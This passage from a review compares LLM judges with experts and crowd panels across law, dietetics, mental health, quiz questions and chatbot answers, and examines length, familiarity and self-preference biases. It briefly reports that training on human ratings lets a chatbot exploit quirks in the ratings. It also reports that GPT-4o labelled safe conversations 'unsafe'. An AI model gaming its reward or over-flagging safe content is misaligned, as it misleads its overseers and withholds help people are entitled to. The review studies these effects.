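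That comparison is weak evidence because their formula sets the minimum agreement at zero, and agreement cannot fall below that. If four professors split two against two over a pair of answers, two of the six possible pairs of professors agree, so the agreement rate is one third. Because that rate is above zero, an even split would count in favour of a shared standard.

Chance agreement is a better baseline. Gemini's answer won 76% of comparisons overall. If two professors each chose it independently at that rate, they would agree on about 64% of comparisons (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement was well above that on policy questions but only slightly above it on the other three kinds. The calculation is rough because the win rate and the agreement figures don't cover exactly the same comparisons. However, professors tended to choose a human answer more often when its author had done well with the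 other professors, which is some separate evidence of a shared standard.

#### Extending the verdicts to other models

The professors had time to assess only two AI systems, so Salinas and colleagues chose a model judge, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, to assess more. They prompted it to act as an experienced contracts professor and to weigh legal accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a first-year student about equally. It had no reference answer, so any legal knowledge it applied had to come from its weights.

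One test compared Maverick with individual professors on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged. It left out one professor at a time and measured how often that professor and Maverick each agreed with the majority of the rest. For each professor, the test excluded about 14% of pairs because the other professors' votes were tied or no other professor had voted. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the best-aligned professor did, and more often than most of the others.

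It is less clear whether Maverick can recognise a good human answer. Salinas and colleagues report only plain agreement for Maverick. The AI answers won about three-quarters of their comparisons with human answers, so a judge that always chose the AI answer would also do well on that measure. The most useful extra figure would be Maverick's agreement on the pairs where most professors preferred the human answer.

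They then had Maverick judge 42,652 new pairs, using four answers per question from each of 11 AI systems as well as the professors' answers. To turn the verdicts into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every contestant a strength and predicts the outcome of a contest from the difference:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

A lead of 1 in strength means a 73% chance of winning. Every AI system ranked above the professors' average. Claude Opus 4.7 was first, ChatGPT 5.4 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

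Professors judged only two of the 11 systems, so the other nine systems' places in the ranking depend on the assumption that Maverick would agree with professors about them too. That assumption is fairly safe for the broad finding that AI answers beat quick human ones, since the professors reached the same verdict on the two systems they judged. It is much less safe for the order of the leading models, and Salinas and colleagues are similarly cautious about systems that ranked close together. Self-preference is unlikely to have distorted the order much, because Meta, which developed Maverick, made none of the ranked systems.

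### Dietetics and mental health

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap between a judge and experts. They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered each one. Ten registered dietitians (averaging 9.6 years' experience) and ten clinical psychologists (averaging 15.2) compared the answers in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs from the request and the two answers, without a reference answer or clinical guideline.

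For each pair, the experts and GPT-4 chose the better answer overall and answered two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate or more personal. The researchers also ran GPT-4 with a prompt saying it was a dietitian or a clinical psychologist. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts under each prompt.

| Question type | Dietetics, plain prompt | Dietetics, expert role | Mental health, plain prompt | Mental health, expert role |
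|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

On which answer was better overall, the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4 with the plain prompt agreed with the experts 11 or 12 points less often. The true gap may be larger, depending on how Szymanski and colleagues combined ten experts' choices before comparing them with GPT-4's, which they don't explain. If they used the majority choice, the fair benchmark is how often one expert matches the majority, typically about 85% when two experts agree 75% of the time.

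The samples are too small for firm conclusions about question types. Each field had 50 narrower questions spread over five types, so each type's percentage is based on about ten questions, and changing one verdict could move it by about ten points. The overall figures are also uncertain. If 64% means 16 of 25 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 80%.

The same caution applies to telling GPT-4 to act as an expert. This raised overall agreement by four points in both fields, equivalent to a changed verdict on one request out of 25. In mental health, it lowered agreement about clarity from 70% to 40%. Together with the Passau result, this suggests that the expert role does little to make GPT-4 judge like an expert.

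#### The reasons each side gave

In their written reasons, the experts often said they rejected an answer because it contained an error or could do harm. One dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates and risk. When an answer suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, a psychologist wrote, "Response A is bad. Like harmful, bad." GPT-4 often missed such problems. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answers, while the experts drew on knowledge that appeared in neither.

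GPT-4 and the experts also understood clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short, well-organised answers in plain language. Some psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. Both GPT-4 and the experts favoured answers that referred people to a professional, and both sometimes gave credit for an encouraging tone.

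GPT-4 gave its reasons only when asked after it had chosen, so it may have made them up to justify the choice. An error it didn't mention could also have affected its choice. But if it had recognised that an answer was dangerous, it would probably have said so at least sometimes.

### Quiz questions in Savaal

Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025) at MIT tried to bring a judge into closer agreement with experts by improving its prompt, but did not succeed. Their paper, *Savaal*, presents a system that writes multiple-choice questions about long documents. They compared its questions with those from a single direct prompt, using GPT-4o to write both, so the judge assessed quiz questions rather than answers.

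The experts had written the documents, so they knew the material unusually well. The 76 experts rated 1,520 questions about 50 conference papers and 21 doctoral dissertations. They rated whether each question was clear, tested understanding and had good answer choices, and whether they would use it in a graduate-level quiz. GPT-4o also rated the questions, using more detailed written criteria than the experts had.

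On the dissertations, the experts and GPT-4o both rated Savaal's questions as better tests of understanding than the direct prompt's, but they disagreed sharply about the answer choices. The experts approved of the choices in 71% of Savaal's questions and 61% of the direct prompt's. GPT-4o approved of only 9.6% and 19%, reversing the experts' ranking of the two methods. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt and used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts, but GPT-4o's correlation with the experts did not improve.

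The experts' ratings may be part of the difficulty. Only five papers had two raters each, and the two raters' scores for the same questions correlated weakly, between 0.04 and 0.32 depending on the quality rated and the method. No prompt can make a judge agree closely with ratings that vary this much from person to person. The experts also gave lower ratings for clarity, choices and usability to questions they had answered incorrectly, a reaction that could not affect GPT-4o's ratings.

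Inconsistency among the experts can explain a low correlation, but not the gap between approval rates of 71% and 9.6%, because random differences between raters would mostly cancel out in an average. GPT-4o must have used a different standard for a good set of choices, possibly because its criteria were more detailed. Noorbakhsh and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of relying on AI judges alone.

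### Why agreement varies so much

Results differ widely across three legal tasks that otherwise have little in common, so the field of the question is not enough to explain the split. Maverick did well against contracts professors, whereas GPT-4o often differed from the official examiners in the Polish exam study. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several models judged whether passages from human rights cases were enough to justify a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappas between 0.2 and 0.4), and the sample of 30 documents was too small to make those figures reliable.

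#### The quality gap between the answers

Judges should find it easier to agree with experts when one answer is clearly better. This probably helped Maverick, since the professors preferred the AI answers by three to one. It may also have helped GPT-4 in Passau, where the student answers ranged from nearly complete to barely relevant. In the dietetics and mental health study, both answers came from fluent models, and the worse answer could sound as good as the better one.

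But the experts in that study still agreed with each other 72% to 75% of the time, so they could often see a difference that GPT-4 missed. Answers that look similar may differ greatly in substance, and recognizing the difference takes knowledge. None of the four studies deliberately varied the quality gap between answers. A researcher could check its effect by reporting the judge's agreement with the experts separately for pairs where the experts were nearly unanimous and pairs where they were split.

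#### How well the experts agree

Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can match them. Several studies with newer judges report both how often experts agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare unlabeled human and AI work on 220 tasks from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The OpenAI team also trained a model to make the same comparisons, but did not consider it a full substitute for the professionals.

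In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and experts compared only ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five experts judging each pair. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers business cases graded with partial credit, and *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks that raters marked against fixed pass-or-fail criteria.

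| Task | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking exam answers | weighted kappa | 0.691 | 0.687 |
| Research ideas | correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Research reports | same choice | 68% | 58% |
| Professional work | same choice | 66% | 71% |
| Business cases | scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Dietetics | same choice | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health | same choice | 60% | 72% |
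| Pass-or-fail criteria | same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The judge's score mostly rises and falls with the experts' agreement rate, so a low score often means the task is hard or subjective. Research reports are an extreme case, where experts agreed on only 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judge scored 68% on them, with an uncertainty range of 54% to 80%.

However, disagreement among experts doesn't explain the results in dietetics and mental health. Those experts agreed with each other at least as often as the professionals in *GDPval* did, yet the gap between GPT-4's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was wider than the trained judge's gap in *GDPval*.

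Similarity between answers does not always explain low agreement between models and experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared 12 models with experts on the quality of replies to hateful posts. When comparing replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B, the model closest to the experts, had an average kappa of only 0.107 with them but 0.390 with the other 11 models. The models would not have agreed this well with each other if the replies had been too similar to tell apart, so they appear to have shared a preference that the experts did not hold.

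#### The strength of the judge

Stronger judges can also close some of the gap. In *InsightPro*, correlation with the experts rose with the strength of the judge, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4 was the judge for the dietetics and mental health results, and a current model might do better on the same answers. But the strength of the judge can't explain why GPT-4 matched the examiners in Passau and not the dietitians or psychologists.

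#### A standard to compare with

The sample solution most likely explains that contrast. In Passau, GPT-4 could compare each student's reasoning with a correct explanation. In the other study, it had to identify a misleading claim about carbohydrates or a premature diagnosis without one. A shared standard also helps human raters agree more, and three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the pass-or-fail criteria in *MKA*.

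A written standard is not always necessary or sufficient for a judge to agree with experts. Maverick matched the contracts professors without a reference answer, probably because first-year contract law is well covered in models' training data. GPT-4o disagreed with the experts in the Polish exam and Savaal studies despite having detailed criteria. In the mental health study, a clinical guideline might have helped GPT-4 notice the premature diagnosis, but it probably would not have helped it recognize that a long, accurate answer can be too much for an anxious client.

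## How judges compare with crowd panels

The uninformed judge represents a reader who doesn't know the field, so a crowd panel is the natural comparison. Model judges often come close to a crowd's average verdict, but there is little evidence that a weak judge such as GPT-3.5 resembles a crowd more than a strong judge does. Crowds also miss many factual errors, so matching them is sometimes the wrong goal.

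### What pooling can fix

A crowd panel supplies many ratings at low cost, and pooling them cancels out careless or eccentric votes. If five people vote independently between two answers, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority will pick it 68% of the time. But pooling makes shared mistakes worse. If the wrong answer sounds confident enough to lower each person's chance to 40%, the majority will pick the better one only 32% of the time.

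A crowd can show what ordinary readers like, which experts may misjudge, but it usually lacks the time and knowledge to check facts. Szymanski and colleagues argue that an average user may not recognise inaccurate dietary advice and is less likely to know the latest clinical guidelines.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked its visitors' votes by having two experts and GPT-4 judge a sample of the same comparisons. Each comparison paired an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a weaker model.

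| Average agreement | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors with experts | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| Experts with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 with visitors | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 79.8% | 77.8% |

The team attributes most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. It puts the gap at 5 to 10 points, which fits the average, but the gap was 14.5 points against Llama and only 1 point against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each vote came from a single visitor, so pooling could not help. In *VisionArena* (2024), where visitors compared answers from models that can read images, votes matched those of PhD students 72% of the time when ties were excluded, and the students matched each other 77% of the time. On everyday requests, then, lay voters often judge nearly as well as better-qualified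 ones.

### Who notices factual errors

The gap can be much wider when people rate answers one at a time. Haduong, Gao and Smith (2024), in *Risks and NLP Design*, collected 60 questions that readers had asked about recipes on cooking blogs. Each question had a human answer from the blog and one from GPT-3, the model family that preceded GPT-3.5. Eight crowdworkers and three experts from culinary training programmes rated one answer to each question without knowing its source.

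| Answers given the top satisfaction rating | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 53.8% |
| Human | 90.3% | 40.0% |

Experts and crowdworkers both gave GPT-3's answers more top ratings than the human answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups differed more clearly in strictness, with crowdworkers giving five out of five so often that their ratings barely distinguished good answers from adequate ones. Each kind of answer received at most 90 expert ratings, and agreement about correctness was low within both groups (Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5). No model judge took part, so the study doesn't show which group one would resemble.

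Some of GPT-3's mistakes were hard to spot without knowing how to bake. One reader asked whether a banana cake would work with only teff flour. GPT-3 replied that it should, though the texture might differ slightly. The blog answered that teff is heavy and has no gluten, so the cake would be dense and probably wouldn't hold together.

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers so they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge, each in 12 ways, and checked and edited the results by hand. The answers were about 100 or 50 words long, and some contained factual or language errors. For example, a correct answer about coping with stress recommended exercise and sleep, while one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

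The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree, GPT-4, and Anthropic's early model Claude-1. The 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, did not specialize in the subjects of the questions and judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of 91%. The table shows how many points an answer lost when it differed in one feature from the correct 100-word version.

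| Change to the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

The crowd penalised halving an answer's length almost twice as heavily as adding three major errors, whereas the experts penalised the errors twice as heavily as the cut in length. Careless voting could explain why all the crowd's penalties are small, since random votes pull every rating towards the middle. But it should shrink both penalties by a similar proportion, so it can't easily explain why the crowd penalised brevity more than errors. The two models penalised major errors heavily but bad grammar even more, which neither group of people did to nearly the same extent.

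A judge may overlook an error, or notice it and prefer the answer anyway. Wu and Aji's second round helps to distinguish these possibilities because judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd rated the correct answer only 26 points above the one with major errors (1056 to 1030), compared with 217 points for the experts and 406 for GPT-4, so the crowd had apparently overlooked the errors. GPT-4 sometimes detected errors but preferred the answer anyway. With the general prompt, it rated 100-word answers with several minor errors above correct 50-word ones (1206 to 1096), but with the accuracy prompt it rated the correct ones higher (1158 to 993).

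GPT-4 had an advantage in this test because it had written the answers, including their errors. Claude-1 hadn't written them, but it too penalised major errors more than the crowd did. The crowd was at a disadvantage because its 377 workers gave about 14 votes each, enough for only one vote per comparison. A panel of five might have done better on errors that some people noticed.

Pooling judgments would help less if an answer's style misled everyone in the same way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers generally found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap widened when the text was more assertive.

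### Who rewards length

In Wu and Aji's comparisons, the longer answer won 67.9% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, 66.8% with Claude-1, 57.1% with the crowd and 51.9% with the experts. Careless votes may explain part of the difference between the models and the crowd, because they would pull the crowd's figure towards 50%.

A much larger comparison seems at first to confirm that GPT-4 favours length more than people do. In *LLMEval*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 243,337 ratings from 2,186 people and 57,511 from GPT-4, mostly to compare ways of rating chatbots. When two answers to a question in their first Chinese set differed in length by at least 300 characters, GPT-4 chose the longer one 78.8% of the time and people chose it 51.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has the stronger bias towards longer answers.

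People called 39.8% of these comparisons a draw, and GPT-4 only 7.6%. Without the draws, people chose the longer answer 85.3% of the time and GPT-4 85.2%. In this study, GPT-4 therefore chose the longer answer more often overall only because it declared fewer draws. Neither figure proves a bias toward longer answers, since they may often have been better.

### On-site, crowd and public raters

Zhang and colleagues also compared on-site raters with paid crowdworkers and members of the public who used a website. The on-site raters gave each answer one to three stars on five criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, while the crowdworkers and the public chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 did both tasks.

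The on-site raters had an average "accuracy" of 0.892. GPT-4 scored 0.908 when it gave stars and 0.688 when it compared pairs. Members of the public did worst, and at least one scored zero. A rating counted as accurate if it was within one standard deviation of the average of all the ratings, including GPT-4's. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the group, and a rater who noticed an error that the others missed would score lower.

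The on-site raters' lead over the crowd is also hard to interpret because the two groups used different methods. GPT-4's accuracy differed by 22 points between those methods, so the star scale may account for much of the lead.

For questions with a definite answer, the on-site raters normally saw hints about the correct answer. In a further experiment without the hints, raters gave scores that were 9.79% higher on average, probably because they missed errors. Instructions can therefore make a crowd better informed, just as a prompt can for a model judge.

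### When the judge and the crowd disagree

Like the two-judge design, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written answers with model-written ones, using both a crowd and a model as judges. The answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and writes an answer from them. For 301 topics, 34 hired writers together produced 903 responses, and GPT-4o produced another 903 from the same passages and instructions. The result is the Crowd RAG Corpus 2025.

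For 65 of the topics, 420 other workers compared 1,352 pairs of responses. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, such as which response was easier to follow or explained things in more detail, giving 47,320 judgments. When the researchers ranked the six responses to each topic from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), GPT-4o's responses averaged 4.2 for overall quality and the human responses averaged 2.8.

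The workers agreed poorly at first, with an average alpha of 0.19. Alpha rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed the votes of roughly the least competent quarter of workers, and to 0.48 when they also excluded the fifth of pairs that had mostly failed to produce a majority. These gains are partly automatic, because the software scored competence by how well each worker's votes fit with everyone else's, so removing the low scorers was bound to raise agreement.

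GPT-4o then judged a sample of the pairs. Its agreement with the crowd's combined verdicts, measured by alpha, was between 0.00 and 0.16, depending on the question and the prompt. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that model judges fail to give consistent and correct judgments, and recommend pairwise comparisons by a crowd. However, a combined crowd verdict cost about $0.30, compared with less than half a cent for a GPT-4o verdict.

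The crowd's judgments mostly record what workers preferred. The researchers left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because workers would have had to compare each response closely with its passages. A judge can reasonably differ from the crowd's preferences, so the study does not establish that GPT-4o's verdicts were incorrect.

Even as a measure of preference, GPT-4o's result is surprisingly low. The average ranks imply that the crowd placed GPT-4o's response above the human one in about 73% of mixed pairs. A judge that always chose GPT-4o's response in mixed pairs and guessed in the rest would probably have reached an alpha above 0.2 on overall quality, but GPT-4o reached only 0.06 to 0.09. Its judgments seem not to reflect even the crowd's broad preference for its responses. This is odd enough that someone should repeat the test with other judges before drawing conclusions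 about model judges in general.

### When the judge agrees with the crowd better than its members do

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) reported a far better result for a newer judge, OpenAI's o3. The study tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for instance by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. The judge started each response at ten points and deducted points for faults listed in a rubric. Then 468 workers on Prolific scored 900 of the responses using similar materials, with an average of 5.2 people scoring each one.

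The alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average score, and 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the others. Neither figure can show that o3 judged more correctly than the workers.

One reason is that o3's comparison is with individual workers rather than a second panel, which is also a problem in Baumgärtel and colleagues' study of summaries. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, two separate panels of five would agree at about 0.57, given the 0.320 for single workers. That means o3 matched the crowd about as well as another five workers would have.

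The other reason is that both figures use the crowd's average as the standard. If the crowd chose the smooth but wrong answer to the invented bread question, a judge that used the facts about starch to choose correctly would agree with the crowd less than a judge that made the same mistake.

Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. When they looked at cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to agree with o3. This is some evidence in o3's favour, but they had written the rubric o3 applied, and their informal inspection is weaker evidence than a blind test by outside experts.

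### Can an uninformed judge stand in for a crowd?

On the Chatbot Arena votes that Zheng and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 agreed with lay readers less than GPT-4 did, even with ties left out. If GPT-3.5 judged like a lay reader, it should have agreed with them more. Like crowds, GPT-3.5 misses many errors. But Oh and colleagues found that it often accepted wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly itself, which is a different failing from not knowing the answer.

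The best evidence that models resemble lay raters comes from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024). They built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, and tested 11 models on it. Where people had given graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, though they call this speculative.

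The comparison mixes expertise with the type of task, because the non-experts rated things like whether a reply fits a conversation, while many of the expert ratings concerned translations or chains of reasoning. One JUDGE-BENCH dataset avoids this problem because experts and a crowd both labelled the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. GPT-4o agreed with neither group, with a kappa of −0.20 against the experts and −0.22 against the crowd. The models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" where people answered "safe".

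How closely a judge agrees with a crowd also varies greatly from one task to another. GPT-4o's kappa with crowd labels was 0.72 on whether news summaries were factually consistent, close to the estimated human ceiling of 0.74, but −0.24 on a larger set of chatbot safety labels.

More recent judges can be closer to experts than to a crowd. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. For consistency, Gemma 3's alpha with the experts was 0.65, while the crowd's was −0.35. Part of that difference arose because the experts and both judges gave mostly high scores for consistency, while the crowd spread its scores more evenly. On fluency, however, both judges and the crowd disagreed with the experts.

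This crowd did not separate the four qualities, whereas the crowd in Gienapp and colleagues' study separated seven qualities better than GPT-4o did. The rating method may partly explain the difference. When workers in that study rated single responses on a scale, alpha was only 0.21 even after correction for competence, about half the figure for pairs. A crowd's weakness on a rating scale may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would compare two answers.

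A judge can also match a crowd's accuracy while making different mistakes. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 415 workers who labeled 3,177 sentence segments from scholarly articles. GPT-4 was 83.6% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the best method of combining the workers' labels. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised accuracy to 87.5% with the best of eight methods, which would hardly be possible if GPT-4 and the crowd had been wrong about the same segments.

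A single judge also doesn't reproduce the variety of a crowd. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes simulated raters that matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). Too much training on human preferences eventually makes a chatbot worse, because the chatbot learns to exploit quirks in the ratings. Training on preferences from a plain GPT-4 judge did not produce this effect, and training on the simulated raters' preferences did so only with added variability in their verdicts.

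None of these studies tested GPT-3.5 and a crowd on the same planted errors, which would be the most direct test. A researcher could give both a set like Wu and Aji's, collect several crowd votes per comparison, and check whether GPT-3.5 and the crowd miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. The researcher would also need to test GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 can stand in for lay readers only if it resembles them more than GPT-4 does.

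### When a crowd is the right target

Matching a crowd is the right target when the research question is about the crowd, such as which of two answers a company's customers will prefer or whether the public finds AI-generated explanations clearer than human ones. A judge that spots an error most readers miss will predict their choices less well. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses Chatbot Arena votes as the ground truth for one of its tests of model judges. That is appropriate for predicting the site's rankings, but a judge that does well on such a test may still be poor at recognising correct answers.

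A crowd can also be a fair standard for accuracy if its members can check the answers, either because the task needs no special knowledge or because they have hints or a reference. It is a poor standard for medical advice or legal analysis, where a fluent answer can contain an error that only a specialist would notice. Wu and Aji's crowd overlooked errors in fluent answers even on a set of 40 general-knowledge questions.

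Researchers who are unsure which case applies can include some pairs where one answer contains a known error. If the panel usually rejects the flawed answer, its verdicts are some evidence of accuracy. Otherwise, its ratings are still a useful record of what people like, but experts should check the facts.

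## In which direction judges depart from people

Consistent biases matter most when a judge compares a human answer with a machine one. The two tend to differ in style, length and predictability, so a judge that reacts to any of these can shift the win rate. Model judges usually favour machine-written text. Their scores can also be too high or too low overall, or bunched in the middle of the scale. People are biased towards text they believe a person wrote.

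### Self-preference in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In an early test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred their own writing to people's. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. All three showed the strongest self-preference when a person had written the other summary.

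Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 on 500 examples raised its accuracy above 90%, and the better a trained model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary in the prompt with an author's name, sometimes the wrong one. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other, swapping the names made no clear difference. Nobody rated the summaries independently, so some of the preference over human summaries may have been deserved.

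Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Their measure is:

bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer when people preferred it) − (how often it picks the other answer when people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of those against them. The difference, a bias of 0.52, was the highest of the eight models tested. GPT-3.5's bias was close to zero.

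The bias figure for GPT-4 may be greatly overstated, because people preferred its answer in 88% of these comparisons. When one side nearly always wins, many of the votes for the other side are mistakes or matters of taste. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better 95% of the time, and that voters and an impartial judge each pick the worse answer 10% of the time, independently. Voters would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of comparisons. The judge would agree with about 90% of those votes but only 36% of the others, and the difference of 0.54 would be counted as bias even though the judge is impartial.

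### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own answers because they favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each word of a text, as it usually can with text it wrote itself. Most of the judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer, often more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written that answer. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the explanation is untested for these two judges.

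Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the cause. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which had a judge compare answers in different languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge also favoured English over Chinese even when the difference in perplexity was the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. Judges still favoured their own outputs on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference), but the ratio was only 1.03 on health questions.

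If style causes the preference, rewriting both answers in one style should reduce it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried this, measuring self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and separate "gold" judgments of their quality. Rewriting cut self-preference by a third to a half, according to a summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). This is harder to do well when a person wrote one of the answers, because the model rewriting it may also fix its mistakes or drop a useful detail. Someone would have to check that each rewritten answer still contains the same claims.

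### A shared taste for machine text

A judge can favour machine-written text without favouring its own. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. The table shows how often people and models chose the option with the machine-written description.

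| Item and author of the machine text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The models were also choosing an item rather than grading the writing, and a buyer may reasonably see a fuller description as a good sign. Still, the difference on products is too large to dismiss easily.

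The same five models had written the machine descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether each model favoured its own. On products, models chose the machine description 78.8% of the time when they had written it and 77.5% when another model had. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points, but not one of 3 points or less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not especially favour each other's text either. Al Zubaer and colleagues similarly found no clear favouritism when GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5's exam answers. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses Laurito and colleagues' public data.

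This result shows the limits of a common remedy for self-preference, which is to take the AI answers from a model unrelated to the judge. Doing so removes any preference for the judge's own text but leaves the much larger preference for machine text in general.

Using a weaker judge does not avoid the problem. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports separate results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose products with descriptions written by GPT-4 89% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% to 88% of the time. For scientific abstracts, the figures were 70% for GPT-3.5 and 77% for GPT-4. If both judges in the two-judge design prefer the AI answers, their agreement may reflect a shared preference for AI writing rather than quality that even an uninformed reader can see.

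### Favouritism or poor judgment

A model that chooses its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own incorrect answer, was most common on questions where the judge was weak.

Even then, the judge may be confused rather than biased. If it can't solve a problem, it may pick its own wrong answer for the same reason it would pick anyone's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. True favouritism is the difference:

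favouritism = (chance of choosing its own inferior answer) − (chance of choosing another model's inferior answer)

They repeated four earlier studies with this correction. On average, poor judging accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. For example, on a set of everyday requests, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own inferior answer with an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points higher than for other models' inferior answers.

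The correction doesn't remove the bias from every judge. On the same requests, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no favouritism, while the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions still showed 9.2 and 11.9 points of favouritism. A stronger judge may make fewer mistakes and still have more real favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after applying their correction.

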